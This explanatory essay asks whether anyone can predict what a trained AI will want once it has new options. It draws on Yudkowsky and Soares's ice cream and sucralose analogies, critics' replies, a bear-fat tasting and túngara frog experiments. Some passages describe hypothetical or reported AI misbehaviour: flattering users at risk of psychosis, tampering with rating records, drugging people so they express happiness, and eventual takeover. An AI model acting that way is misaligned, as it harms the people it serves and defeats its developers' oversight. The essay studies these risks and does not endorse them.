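# Can anyone predict what a trained AI will want once it has new options?

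## What it means to predict a trained system's wants

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. One open problem is predicting what a system will pursue in circumstances that differ from its training, including some that nobody anticipated. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody can do this. They compared the task to predicting ice cream from the evolutionary pressures that shaped human appetite. Their critics think the predictions are easier than this comparison suggests. Both positions depend on how training works and on what counts as a prediction.

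### How training changes a model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or "weights". Engineers write a program that sets these numbers using a method called gradient descent, rather than setting them by hand.

Take a language model, which predicts text. The program feeds it a passage, say "the dog chased the", and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A loss function turns the quality of the guess into a single number, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.1 for the right token means a loss of about 2.3; a probability of 0.5 means about 0.7. The program then works out, for every parameter separately, how much the loss would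 have changed if that parameter had been a little larger. These slopes together make up the gradient. Last, the program nudges each parameter against its slope,

new value = old value − step size × slope,

and goes on to the next batch of text.

One can do this by hand with a single parameter. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)² and w starts at 1. The loss is 4 and the slope, 2(w − 3), is −4, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. The next step moves w to 1.72, and after enough steps w is close to 3. A real run works the same way, except that there may be a trillion parameters and nobody knows in advance which values give a low loss.

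The training program computes the slope of the loss and strengthens whatever internal arrangement lowers it, whether or not an engineer would have chosen that arrangement. No step in this procedure specifies a goal for the system.

Developers apply the method in stages. The first is pre-training, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey whose writing team included over 100 independent experts. This produces a "base model", which can continue almost any text but has not been specifically trained as an assistant. The next stage, post-training, includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, people or software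 score them, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works.

The companies describe their own models in similar terms. OpenAI writes in its April 2026 documentation for GPT-5.5 that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement to think at length before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that post-training was "aimed at making it an assistant whose behavior aligns with the values" in Claude's constitution. "Aimed at" is accurate, because the constitution records what the company hopes for, while training acts on what the model outputs. The forecasting problem is to predict how closely the trained model's wants will match those hopes.

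In this report, the *training signal* is whatever determines which changes to a system persist. For an AI this is a loss or a reward, and for an animal it is reproductive success. The *training history* is the training signal together with the data, the situations and the order in which they came.

### The comparison with natural selection

Natural selection is the only process besides AI training known to have produced complicated wants by rewarding outward results, which is why animals are relevant here. Mutation and the mixing of genes produce variants, and the variants that leave more offspring spread their genes. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that both processes blindly adjust inner parameters until the required behaviour comes out.

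They also describe where the resemblance between natural selection and gradient descent ends. Selection acts on a genome, from which a whole brain then has to grow. The human genome has about 3 billion bases at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and selection could add only a few bits of information per generation. Gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter of the network itself. Llama 3.1 405B, a model they use as an example, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, around a thousand times the size of the genome. Selection can also produce new ways of building an organism, whereas gradient descent works within an architecture that engineers have fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against loose biological analogies for reasons like these, so each point of the comparison needs its own justification.

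### Behaviour, wants and power

"Want" here means a lasting disposition to steer towards some outcomes over others, so we can discuss what a system wants without deciding whether it feels anything. For example, a chess program wants to win in this sense.

What a system does is much easier to observe than what it wants. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which beavers plugged holes in response to the sound of running water and ignored visible leaks that the experimenters had made silent. A naturalist who had only seen beavers plug ordinary leaks might have concluded that they want a watertight dam. Among the beaver's ancestors, the sound and the leak occurred together, and the behavior came to depend on the sound. The sound is a *proxy*, meaning something that accompanied the training target during training and that the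 system learned in its place. A silent leak is *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the situations met in training, and the proxy no longer accompanies the target there.

What a system would do with more power is a further question. Imagine a beaver that can get earplugs. If it wants quiet, it can wear them and let the dam rot. If it wants an intact dam, they are useless. If it wants neither and only has a reflex triggered by the sound of water, it will never look for earplugs. The silent-leak studies do not show whether the beaver wants quiet or only has the reflex, since in both cases it would ignore the leak. The earplugs are an example of *new options*, which are actions or objects that were not available in training. New options matter more than unfamiliarity alone, because an unfamiliar situation may only confuse a system, while a new option can give it a way to get what it already wanted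 without doing what its training rewarded.

So past good behaviour alone doesn't show what a system wants. Even someone who knows what it wants can't predict what it would do with more power without also knowing what options that power would give it.

### Three foods and a sweetener

The difficulty is called *underdetermination*, which means that several different wants fit the training history equally well. In a toy example, an animal evolves in a place with three sweet foods, and the sweeter ones hold more energy. The scores below are invented, and only their order matters.

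| Food | Calories | Activation of the sweet receptor |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | 1 | 1 |
| Bananas | 2 | 2 |
| Honey | 3 | 3 |
| Sucralose | 0 | 4 |

If we leave out the last row for now, two candidate wants give the same ranking, with honey first, bananas second and strawberries third. One is a want for calories, and the other is a want for activation of the sweet receptor, the molecule on the tongue that responds to sugar. An animal that wants calories and an animal that wants sweetness will make the same choice at every meal. Selection can act only on what the animals do and what becomes of them, so it can't favor one want over the other. Observing a million more meals of fruit and honey wouldn't distinguish them either.

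The two animals agree about every food so far, but they would disagree about sucralose, an artificial sweetener. It is about 600 times sweeter than table sugar, according to *Aspartame and Other Sweeteners in Food*, a guide from the FDA, the US food regulator. MedlinePlus, a US government health information service, lists it as having no or very low calories. Gram for gram, the animal that wants sweetness would therefore rank sucralose first, above honey, while the animal that wants calories would rank it last, below strawberries.

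The animal might also want a mixture of the two, with weight *a* on calories and weight 1 − *a* on sweetness. The three natural foods still score 1, 2 and 3 whatever *a* is, but sucralose scores 4(1 − *a*). It beats honey when *a* is below one quarter, loses to strawberries when *a* is above three quarters, and otherwise falls between them. The animal's choices among the natural foods therefore fit infinitely many possible wants and carry no information about *a*, which determines where sucralose ranks.

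Some animals, and some people, could have encountered intense sweetness with hardly any energy behind it. The FDA guide includes intense sweeteners from three plants: stevia leaves, monk fruit from southern China, and the West African katemfe fruit, which contains proteins 2,000 to 3,000 times sweeter than sugar. Such cases could separate a want for sweetness from a want for energy only if they were common enough, and choosing wrongly harmful enough, for selection to act on the difference. A few plants in a few regions probably fall short of that. Still, how much a history leaves open about what is wanted depends on how many such cases it contains, and a developer, unlike natural selection, can try to add some on purpose.

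Forecasting isn't hopeless despite underdetermination, because learning methods have an *inductive bias*, a tendency to settle on some of the solutions that fit and pass over others. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains junk food this way. Ancestral animals had to eat before they were intelligent, and it was easier for genes to connect a taste bud to an existing reward system than to connect that system to a concept as complicated as nutrition. Someone who understood this bias well enough could have guessed that a taste for sweetness would evolve, though this explanation comes from people who already knew the outcome.

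The same page offers an AI version. During training, answers that help a person are mostly the same as answers that make the person say they were helped, so the data fit both wants. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current models have learned something nearer to pleasing the user, and they connect this with models that flatter people, even users at risk of psychosis. This is their interpretation, and they offer no experiment that would distinguish it from other explanations of flattery.

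This case differs from the food example because, if human ratings supply the reward, approval is itself the training signal. A model that wants approval has therefore learned the signal faithfully. The developers departed from their intention earlier, when they chose ratings to stand in for help. A model could also learn the wrong thing from the ratings and want something that merely went along with approval, such as an agreeable tone, which it might then keep up with a user who finds it infuriating. Anyone forecasting the outcome has to consider both how well ratings represent help and what the model learns from them.

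### Coarse and fine, before and after

Suppose now that somebody claims to be able to predict what a trained system will want. Two things need asking about the claim.

Forecasts differ in how specific they are. A *coarse forecast* names the kind of thing a system will want, such as sweet food, fatty food, or the approval of users. A *fine forecast* names the particular thing, such as ice cream, or sucralose in coffee. The difference is one of degree, and coarser forecasts are easier to get right. At the extreme, "it will want something that went along with reward in training" is nearly impossible to get wrong but gives a developer almost no information. Whether a coarse forecast is good enough depends on what it has to rule out. "People like sweet things" is quite useful to a company planning a range of desserts. But "the model seeks approval" leaves open whether the model will work hard,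 flatter people, or tamper with the record of their ratings if it gets the chance, and a developer would need quite different precautions for each.

Forecasts also differ in what the forecaster gets to look at. A forecast from the training history alone uses the training signal, the data and any theory of the learning method, so a forecaster could in principle make it before training begins. A forecast that also uses the finished system can draw on tests of its behaviour or a study of its internal workings. An expert may know a great deal about how to train a model and still know very little about the model that training produces. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI engineers write readable code that adjusts the AI's numbers, but the AI is the numbers themselves, which engineers seldom look at.

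Sucralose shows that having the finished system can make prediction much easier. It would take a remarkable theory to predict from the ancestral diet that people would enjoy a sugar molecule with three chlorine atoms attached, but once a sample exists, a person can simply taste it. Before then, one would have to understand the taste receptor well enough to work out which molecules would activate it. A similar problem arises with an AI, because some of the options people worry about, such as control over its own ratings, are ones that nobody would give it just to see what happens.

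In practice the two kinds of forecast overlap. Anthropic evaluates snapshots of its models at several points during training, so a forecast can draw on a partly trained system well before training ends. Outsiders who forecast from a system's training history usually have only a rough description of that history. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text in the training corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest option on the form, and describes the contents in a few general phrases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent across the field.

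Disputes over prediction depend on these two distinctions. Two people may agree on every fact about evolution, yet one calls human tastes unforeseeable and the other calls them obvious. The first may want the exact dessert predicted from the ancestral diet alone, while the second accepts "sweet and fatty" as an answer or allows experiments on a human tongue. They would still have to argue about which sort of forecast is good enough to act on when the system is an AI.

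## The argument that no one could have predicted ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in *You Don't Get What You Train For*, the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the book's online supplement, the chapter begins with two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, watching apes roam the savannah and trying to predict how they will turn out. Such visitors might try to predict what the apes' descendants will like to eat.

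In Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), a blog post that retells the passage, the aliens have studied evolution closely and know that selection gave people a craving for nutrients that supply digestible energy, such as fat and sugar. They might even work out that people will crave salt, because the body has to keep its salinity steady. So they expect people to like something fatty, sweet and salty, and they come up with raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. People actually mass-produce ice cream and send it to grocery stores.

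The aliens' biology is fine. Ice cream is fatty and sweet, with a little salt in it, so their coarse forecast comes true. They go wrong on the fine forecast, because a great many foods fit "fatty, sweet and salty" and bear fat with honey fits it better than ice cream does. To get from the apes to ice cream they would also have needed to know that people would find cattle easier to domesticate than bears, as Signore Galilei points out, and that somebody would learn to freeze cream. (The same blogger served the bear fat to about ten people, and most of them liked it, but it still isn't what the shops sell.)

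Sucralose is harder for the aliens to predict than ice cream. The chapter also uses this example, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). "People will seek out food that is rich in energy" would have been a good forecast for all of prehistory, but people later built factories for a sweetener that supplies no energy. So even the coarse forecast fails if the aliens state it in terms of energy. It would succeed if they stated it in terms of taste, but they would only know to do that if they knew how selection had built the appetite.

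Somebody who knows exactly how a company trained its AI is in much the same position. They could say roughly what the training rewarded and still not know what the AI would do once it had new options. Yudkowsky and Soares do predict, in broad terms, that the AI will end up steering towards something its developers didn't intend. AI Frontiers reports that they separate "hard calls" about details from "easy calls" about the overall course of events. For example, we can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human player even if we don't know which moves it will choose. Their best-known easy call, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, needs further premises about power and resources.

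### From condoms to bear fat

The argument began as an explanation of human nature. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why evolution produced people who use condoms. Natural selection has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through relatives. An animal that wanted only this would eat because it believed it needed food to reproduce, and it would give up candy as soon as candy got in the way. No human even had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

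Yudkowsky explains that animals had rewards long before they had foresight. An animal that eats sugary food in the autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has offspring in summer, but for millions of years no animal could have followed that chain of reasoning. Selection could still produce a brain that made apples taste good, and then the animal only had to work out how to get more apples. When animals that could plan far ahead appeared, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. That was a small change compared with rebuilding the animal around the goal of leaving descendants. Selection's single criterion, leaving descendants, had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", which now include desires for chocolate, Bach, and sex with birth control.

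This explains why human wants differ from what selection rewarded. It doesn't show that an observer couldn't have predicted the difference, since a want can depart from the training signal in a predictable way, as a sweet tooth perhaps did. The essay also hardly discusses AI. The later argument depends on both the claim that such differences are unpredictable and its application to AI.

Ice cream was supposed to be an example of a preference that no one could have predicted. Yudkowsky's earlier version of the example depended on quantity. He said that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. A reader replied in an online comment that this is false. Honey is about 82% sugar, and animal fat is close to 100% fat with about 0.15% salt. If honey has no salt, mixtures of the two have the following compositions.

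| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ice cream | 20% | 10% | 0.08% |
| Half honey, half animal fat | 41% | 50% | 0.075% |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 24.6% | 70% | 0.105% |

A mixture of equal parts honey and fat has twice the sugar and five times the fat of ice cream. The mixture with more fat exceeds ice cream on all three measures. Some ancestral people could also have got salt from natural deposits or the sea.

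The person who replied, apparently Yudkowsky, conceded the point but said the analogy still held, though it had become harder to explain to a general audience. People prefer a food that didn't exist in the ancestral environment and lacks the micronutrients that reliably came with ancestral food. They also want it frozen, which nothing obvious about the ancestral diet would suggest.

The concession helps the argument. In the older version, ice cream is a *superstimulus*, an exaggerated form of something that animals already respond to. But if people simply liked whatever had the most sugar, fat and salt, the aliens could easily have predicted what they would eat by taking the ancestral diet and increasing all three. The bear-fat version includes this objection in the story. The aliens reason this way and predict fat and honey, but people eat ice cream instead.

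Human taste does seem to be more complicated than wanting as much sugar and fat as possible. The commenter mentioned an experiment in which people most liked ice cream with about 15% sugar and 15% fat, far below the maximum of either. Another suggestion in the discussion was that people reject food above a certain sweetness, and that cold dulls sweetness enough for them to accept more sugar. That is speculation, although melted ice cream does taste sweeter than frozen. If it is right, the aliens would have needed to know about both the limit and the effect of cold to come close to predicting ice cream.

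### Where the unpredictability comes from

Selection keeps whatever works, and what works soonest is usually what is easiest to make from existing parts. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses squirrels as an example. Their ancestors had to survive winter long before any of them could have understood what winter was. Mutation and genetic variation produced squirrels with many different inclinations, and those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more often, until squirrels had a compulsion to hoard. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes, and was clever enough to plan for it, would store nuts more effectively, because it would choose safer hiding places and remember them. The few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention found that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide, apparently mostly because they forget where they put them.

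Taste buds were also easier to evolve than a desire for nutrition itself, which would have needed genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of how a food's healthiness relates to its taste and smell, and for connecting that knowledge to appetite. This makes forecasting harder because the easiest mechanism depends on what the animal's brain was already like at the time, which an observer wouldn't know just from knowing that selection favored good nutrition.

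Soares thinks something similar happens in AI training, though the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also discusses how gradient descent differs from natural selection. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Clearer Thinking, 2025), he said that a model has to start performing tolerably while it is still crude, so training strengthens shallow tendencies that help early on, and these get tangled up with everything the model learns later. His example was a model that invents court cases when a user asks for a legal brief. Pre-training rewards text that resembles what a lawyer would have written, and a brief with made-up cases resembles a real one much more closely than "I don't know" does. On his account, the tendency to write lawyer-like text overpowers the later training to follow instructions, even when the user begs the model not to make anything up. He called this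 his best guess, since nobody can read the model's internals well enough to check. The same behaviour might also come from a model that can't tell which cases it remembers and which it is inventing, which would be a lack of ability rather than an unintended want.

Even a forecaster who watched the whole of training might not be able to tell which want had formed. Soares asks the listener to consider two theories about ancestral humans. On one, they care about reproduction and will compete for places in sperm banks as soon as sperm banks exist. On the other, they care about other things and will invent birth control. Both theories predict that smarter ancestral humans will have more surviving children. An observer who sees this happen has learned nothing about which theory is true, which one can see from the rule for updating odds:

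odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation on theory A ÷ probability of the observation on theory B).

If both theories make an observation equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Ordinary meals are like this, however many the observer sees. The observer needs to see behaviour that is more likely under one theory than the other. Soares suggests that ancestral humans "going to town on honeycomb" might have hinted at a sweet tooth. As an invented example, suppose people have a 60% chance of eating more honey than is useful to them if they want sweetness, and a 20% chance if they want nutrition. Seeing this happen once would triple the odds in favour of sweetness.

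Soares applies this to the claim that AI models are getting better behaved. One would see steady improvement if developers were learning to give models the right wants, but also if the models had odd wants that overlap with the right ones during training. He therefore puts more weight on the failures, especially chatbots that have encouraged users in a psychotic state. He says these models, when asked in the abstract, answer that one should tell such a person to get some sleep, but may do something else in a real conversation. This at least shows that a model can give the right answer about its conduct without acting on it. It is weaker evidence about what the model wants instead, since the drive to flatter that Soares suggests is one of several explanations that would fit.

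There can also be more than two candidates. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, another page of the supplement, describes an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might have come to like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks from the owner, or seeing bright colours. Most likely, according to the page, it would have many such preferences. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a human example in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue from 2023. A child whose parents punish stealing learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Alexander thinks a few people learn only the part about getting caught, but most acquire at least some real aversion to theft, and at least a few of them would keep it even if they had absolute power. On this account, children have an inductive bias, and a forecaster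 who knew it could predict what they learn better than chance.

Chance and circumstance also make values hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a rerun of evolution would produce different values, though their main example is kindness, not food. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess that our primate ancestors needed to predict one another and did it by using their own brains as models of other brains. The modeled feelings partly became their own, which is why people wince when they see someone else hurt a toe. They suggest that general goodwill grew out of accidents like this, when our ancestors weren't yet clever enough to handle their alliances by explicit reasoning.

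A species that was good at mathematics before it began to live in large groups might instead have developed finely graded kin instincts, with one level of care for an individual who shares 50% of its genes, another for one who shares 12.5%, and no warmth towards strangers. Accidents of culture also affect what a species comes to value. According to the argument, Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and that they have equal standing before him, played a real part in ending slavery. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to each such event, and its history would have diverged further and further from ours.

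Nobody has rerun human evolution, so this argument covers what could have happened but not how often it would. The authors write that they would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, which is far from an estimate. Animals offer some support for the argument. AI Frontiers cites the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and slows its escape. The usual explanation is that peahens prefer males with showy tails. Someone who understood that principle might have predicted that some birds would evolve an extravagant ornament, but it is hard to see how they could have predicted that the peacock's would be a fan of blue and green eyespots.

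Besides predicting which wants will form, a forecaster has to predict the new options, because the system itself may create them. People became clever enough to manufacture food, and the tastiest things they could eat became unhealthy. The same ability that made humans look so successful by natural selection's standard also produced sweeteners and contraceptives, which let people satisfy their wants in ways that don't meet that standard. If a system is much smarter than the forecaster, the forecaster has to guess at inventions they couldn't have come up with.

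### Three gaps between intention and outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to AI, where they see three ways things can go wrong. Developers may train for something other than what they intend. The system may form motives other than the ones they trained for. And a more powerful system may satisfy those motives in ways that nobody saw during training. Soares drew roughly these distinctions on Clearer Thinking, although he revised them as he talked and admitted that it can be hard to tell which problem one is looking at.

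| Gap | Food example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| From intention to training signal | None | Developers want helpfulness and reward approval |
| From training signal to motive | A taste for sweetness instead of energy, which sucralose exposes | A drive to flatter |
| From motive to its fulfilment | Ice cream instead of bear fat with honey | Drugging people so that they express happiness |

The food analogy has no gap between intention and training signal, because natural selection intends nothing. AI developers do have intentions, and ratings are only a stand-in for them. Soares points out one way the ratings can fail. If nobody who rated answers during training was prone to psychosis, the ratings contain no evidence that flattery can harm such a person.

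Sucralose illustrates the gap between what evolution selected for and what an animal ends up wanting. Wanting sweetness already differed from wanting energy in the ancestral environment, and sucralose made the difference visible by providing sweetness without energy. The squirrel's hoarding is another example. In an AI, the gap would be between a reward for good answers and whatever the model came to want from being trained on that reward.

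The ice cream example is about predicting what will satisfy a motive once the motive is known. Even if the aliens know exactly which tastes humans have, they still have to work out what humans will make once they have cattle, sugar plantations and freezers. AI Frontiers gives a similar example of an AI that has come to want people to express happiness. During training, it could get this only by giving good answers. With more control over its surroundings, it might discover that drugs work better. If its motive is stranger than that, what best satisfies it may be as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

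An AI with some concern for humans, among many other preferences, might still want to change them. Soares gives the example of wolves. Humans had a useful relationship with wolves and cared about them a little, but kept breeding them towards what they preferred, and the result was dogs.

The best-known example therefore supports less of the argument than one might expect. The aliens who predict bear fat get human appetites about right, but they fail to predict farming, refrigeration and the effect of cold on the tongue. Showing that they could have guessed ice cream would only answer a point about how people satisfy their wants. It would leave open whether anyone could have known beforehand that people would want the sweet taste rather than the sugar.

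## The reply that human tastes were predictable

Some critics think the aliens would have come close to predicting ice cream if they had spent a little longer studying farming, digestion and disease. Bear fat with honey may also have been a better guess than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, and a taste test could check this.

### The bear-fat tasting

In November 2025, the blogger Signore Galilei served bear fat with honey and salt flakes at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. The aliens in the book predict *raw* bear fat, but the blogger used rendered fat to avoid parasites. The guests ate it mostly on bread or crackers. About ten people came, and six filled in a form that asked them to rate, out of ten, how much they enjoyed the snack and how much they enjoy ice cream.

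| Rater | Bear fat, honey and salt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10 | 10 |
| Anonymous | 9 | 10 |
| Skyler | 10 | 7 |
| Anonymous | 7 | 9 |
| Jenn | 8 | 6 |
| Eneasz | 7 | 9 |

Three of the six preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one liked them equally. Both foods average 8.5, but the gap between a person's two scores ranges from three points in favour of bear fat to two points in favour of ice cream. With so much variation, the average gap would be uncertain by about 2.2 points in either direction, at the 95% level, even if the six people had been picked at random. These scores are compatible with a clear preference for either food in the wider population.

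The raters were not a random sample, either. Signore Galilei pointed out that they had chosen to come and stayed long enough to fill in the form. They may have enjoyed the novelty. They were also comparing a snack they had just tasted, topped with fancy salt and local raw honey, with their memory of ice cream that may have been ordinary. The blogger ate a mass-produced ice cream sandwich about an hour later and thought it was maybe worse than the bear fat, but much prefers the hand-made ice cream from a local shop.

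Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded, and commented that the snack is not a popular supermarket treat. He guessed that some of his admirers were so set on proving him wrong that they had declared it delicious, or that they hadn't much liked ice cream to begin with. (The Loop (2025), a magazine produced at Inkhaven, ran a joke advertisement for the snack that cut his comment to "Superior taste…success".) Signore Galilei, who comments as aggliu, answered that the keenest tasters seemed sincere and went back for more, and that because bears are wild animals, it would be hard to find enough autumn bear fat even for a food truck.

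If nobody could supply supermarkets with bear fat, its absence there is weak evidence about its taste. The tasting is also weak evidence that bear fat could compete with ice cream, but it gives some support to the coarse forecast, since no rater gave this unfamiliar food less than a 7. One reader suggested a better way to compare the two foods by setting up two free stalls in a city where almost nobody knows the joke, making people try a little of each, and seeing which one they want a full helping of. The reader was extremely confident that people would choose ice cream.

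### What a more careful alien might have noticed

Another reader of the tasting post doubted that ice cream was so hard to predict. People mass-produce foods that are easy to mass-produce, so the fat will come from a tame plant-eater and the sugar from a plant. Bears are dangerous, slow to breed and hard to fence in. They also eat some meat, and each step up the food chain loses roughly 90% of the energy. Milking an animal produces calories more efficiently than killing it. An alien who thought about this for five minutes would have replaced the bear fat with cream and the honey with plant sugar.

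Digestion supports the same conclusion. Cream is fine droplets of fat in water, which the stomach handles more easily than a large lump of pure fat. The commenter suggested that this is why people fry potatoes in beef fat and spread butter on bread, but eat bowls of frozen cream. He recommended eating a thousand calories of pure fat as a test. Someone else had already tried something similar with 150 ml of olive oil (over 1,200 calories), and reported some nausea after drinking it quickly but no trouble when sipping it over 45 minutes. So the effect may be real but too small to explain these eating habits.

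Disgust at raw meat from an unfamiliar animal is useful because the meat may carry parasites. The disgust can disappear once people trust the source, as with sushi or the raw pork that Germans eat in sandwiches. An alien who knew this would have expected people to hesitate over raw bear fat even if they would like the flavour.

The commenter admitted that this reasoning leads to cream and plant sugar, and that ice cream in particular is "a bit harder" to predict. He didn't think the missing step mattered much, because people also drink milkshakes and so can't care very much whether the dessert is solid. He advised anyone who finds human tastes unpredictable to "put in the work".

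Supply explains why shops don't sell bear fat, but pigs are common and lard is cheap. If supply had been the main obstacle, lard with honey and salt should have become a popular treat. People do eat similar things. One reader's father-in-law had enjoyed a sandwich of lard, honey and chestnuts in the Alps, and another reader thought that the aliens' recipe, without its insistence on bears and raw fat, amounts to maple-glazed bacon. Bacon is popular, but if both bacon and ice cream count as successes for the aliens, their forecast was very coarse.

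### The charge of hindsight

Others replied that all these explanations come from people who already know about ice cream. It is much easier to find reasons for a known outcome than to predict it. One way to check such reasons is to ask whether they would explain a different outcome equally well. Suppose that shops sold tubs of honeyed lard and hardly anyone had heard of ice cream. A commenter could have given good reasons for that too: pigs live on scraps, lard keeps without a freezer, it holds more energy per gram than cream, and many adults can't digest the sugar in milk. By the rule for updating odds, an explanation that fits both outcomes about equally well is no evidence that its author could have predicted which one would happen.

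Domestication holds up better under this check than the other explanations, because it would be hard to use it to explain a world where the most popular dessert was made with bear fat. It narrows the source of the fat to a few farm animals and some plants, but gives no reason to expect cream rather than lard.

According to one reader, to predict chocolate ice cream the aliens would have to understand the chemistry of living things on Earth, how mammals raise their young, how parasites work, and how insect and human nervous systems work, because plants might make something like caffeine and people might enjoy it. The reader suspected that this is far more than anybody knows about the equivalent facts for a future superintelligent AI.

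Another reader asked the commenter whether he could make a similar prediction about some feature of the evolved world that he didn't already know about, which would have been a fair test. He said it was the right first question to consider but declined to try, because he had never meant to defend forecasts from the ancestral environment. His explanations rely on what anyone can observe now, such as which animals people farm and how a bowl of fat feels in the stomach. An alien who wanted the right answer would surely test humans directly by feeding them fat.

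He compared the situation to driving in fog. A driver who can see only ten feet ahead needs to be able to stop within ten feet, but doesn't need to know what lies at the bottom of a distant cliff. Thousands of years passed between the first livestock and the spread of ice cream, which left plenty of time to notice that people treat cream and rendered fat differently.

In this reply, he gives up the claim that an observer could have forecast human tastes from the training history alone, and argues instead that nobody needs to. Whether he is right about AI depends on how much time passes between the first signs of a want and when the system can act on it freely, and on whether mistakes along the way are small enough to correct. He agrees that people are often foolish enough to go ahead faster than they can see what is coming.

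Yudkowsky's own claim allows that a diligent observer might have predicted human tastes. In the same comment as his concession about honey and animal fat, mentioned in the previous section, he wrote that the food that comes closest to maxing out human taste buds seems almost impossible to have predicted "by any simple means". Someone who studies farming, digestion and the nervous system for years isn't using simple means. So the dispute is about how much work a forecast takes and whether anyone will have done it in time.

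### Supply or appetite

A further objection concerns what happens when people gain new options, which is when the forecasts are supposed to fail. Suppose people would prefer bear fat with honey and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm. As technology improved and bear fat became cheap, they would switch to it. The forecast would fail while people were weak and come true once they were powerful, the reverse of what the example was supposed to illustrate.

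The reader who made this reply thought the wider argument still held. Bear fat with honey is surely not the best possible food by human standards. People who could engineer any food they liked and alter their own taste buds would probably choose something much stranger than bear fat or ice cream, and might give up physical food for simulated meals. That seems plausible, but it is also a forecast about options that don't exist yet, and others in the discussion doubted that people who like natural food would ever accept these changes.

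The objection also depends on people liking bear fat more than ice cream, and a handful of evenly split scores can't establish that. The modest popularity of honeyed lard is evidence against it. Still, what people buy depends on price as well as on what they want, and sucralose is a better example than ice cream in this respect. People buy sucralose even though sugar is cheap and available nearly everywhere, so a shortage of sugar can't be the reason.

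### Forecasting a frog's preferences from its history

Experiments on animals avoid the problem of supply, because the experimenter can give the animal an unfamiliar option and watch what it does. They also let researchers test forecasts. The túngara frog, a small frog of Central and South America, is a good subject because females find mates by ear. In a phonotaxis experiment, researchers play recorded or synthetic calls through loudspeakers and see whether the female moves towards them.

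The biologists Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan tried to predict these responses in *Neural networks predict response biases of female túngara frogs* (1998). They used simulated evolution to train simple artificial neural networks, selecting them only for their ability to recognise the túngara frog's call. They then tested the networks on many calls not used in the selection and compared the networks' responses with those of real females.

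The match was "remarkably accurate" and held across several network architectures. The networks predicted how strongly females would respond to each of many sounds, which is much more specific than predicting that they would like something resembling their own species' call. The networks were far simpler than a frog's brain, and they were selected without using the females' responses to the unfamiliar calls. Phelps and Ryan concluded that a female's response to a strange call may often be a by-product of a sensory system that evolved just to recognise her own species.

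That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to predict off-distribution behaviour from a training signal, but the signal alone was not enough. In *History influences signal recognition*, Phelps and Ryan (2000) gave groups of networks different evolutionary histories. All the groups became equally good at recognising the túngara call, but they responded differently to unfamiliar calls. The networks whose simulated history was closest to the frog's reconstructed history best predicted how real females responded.

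This experiment is an example of underdetermination. Someone who knew the final task and saw that every group of networks performed it equally well could not have told from this which group would respond to a new sound as a frog does. They would also have needed to know which calls the frog's ancestors had listened for. For an AI, the equivalent would be knowing the earlier stages of training and their order.

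Phelps, Ryan and Rand (2001), in *Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs*, used the networks to suggest a new experiment. Networks with a realistic history had a leftover bias towards calls resembling those of the frog's ancestors. The researchers then tested female frogs for the same bias and found it. This answers the charge of hindsight better than comparisons with previously recorded responses, because the researchers found the bias in the networks before they tested the frogs for it.

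Unlike in the ice cream case, the experimenters chose all the sounds, so nobody had to predict what a frog would create if it could make any sound it liked. The networks could rank the sounds they were given but couldn't come up with new ones. The new calls were also all variations on a kind of sound that frogs had been hearing for millions of years.

### Forecasting from the tongue

A forecaster can study the mechanism that an animal's past produced instead of simulating that past. Humans taste sweetness mainly through one receptor, a pair of proteins called T1R2 and T1R3 on the surface of certain taste bud cells. When a sugar molecule binds to the outer part of the pair, the receptor changes shape and the cell sends a signal towards the brain.

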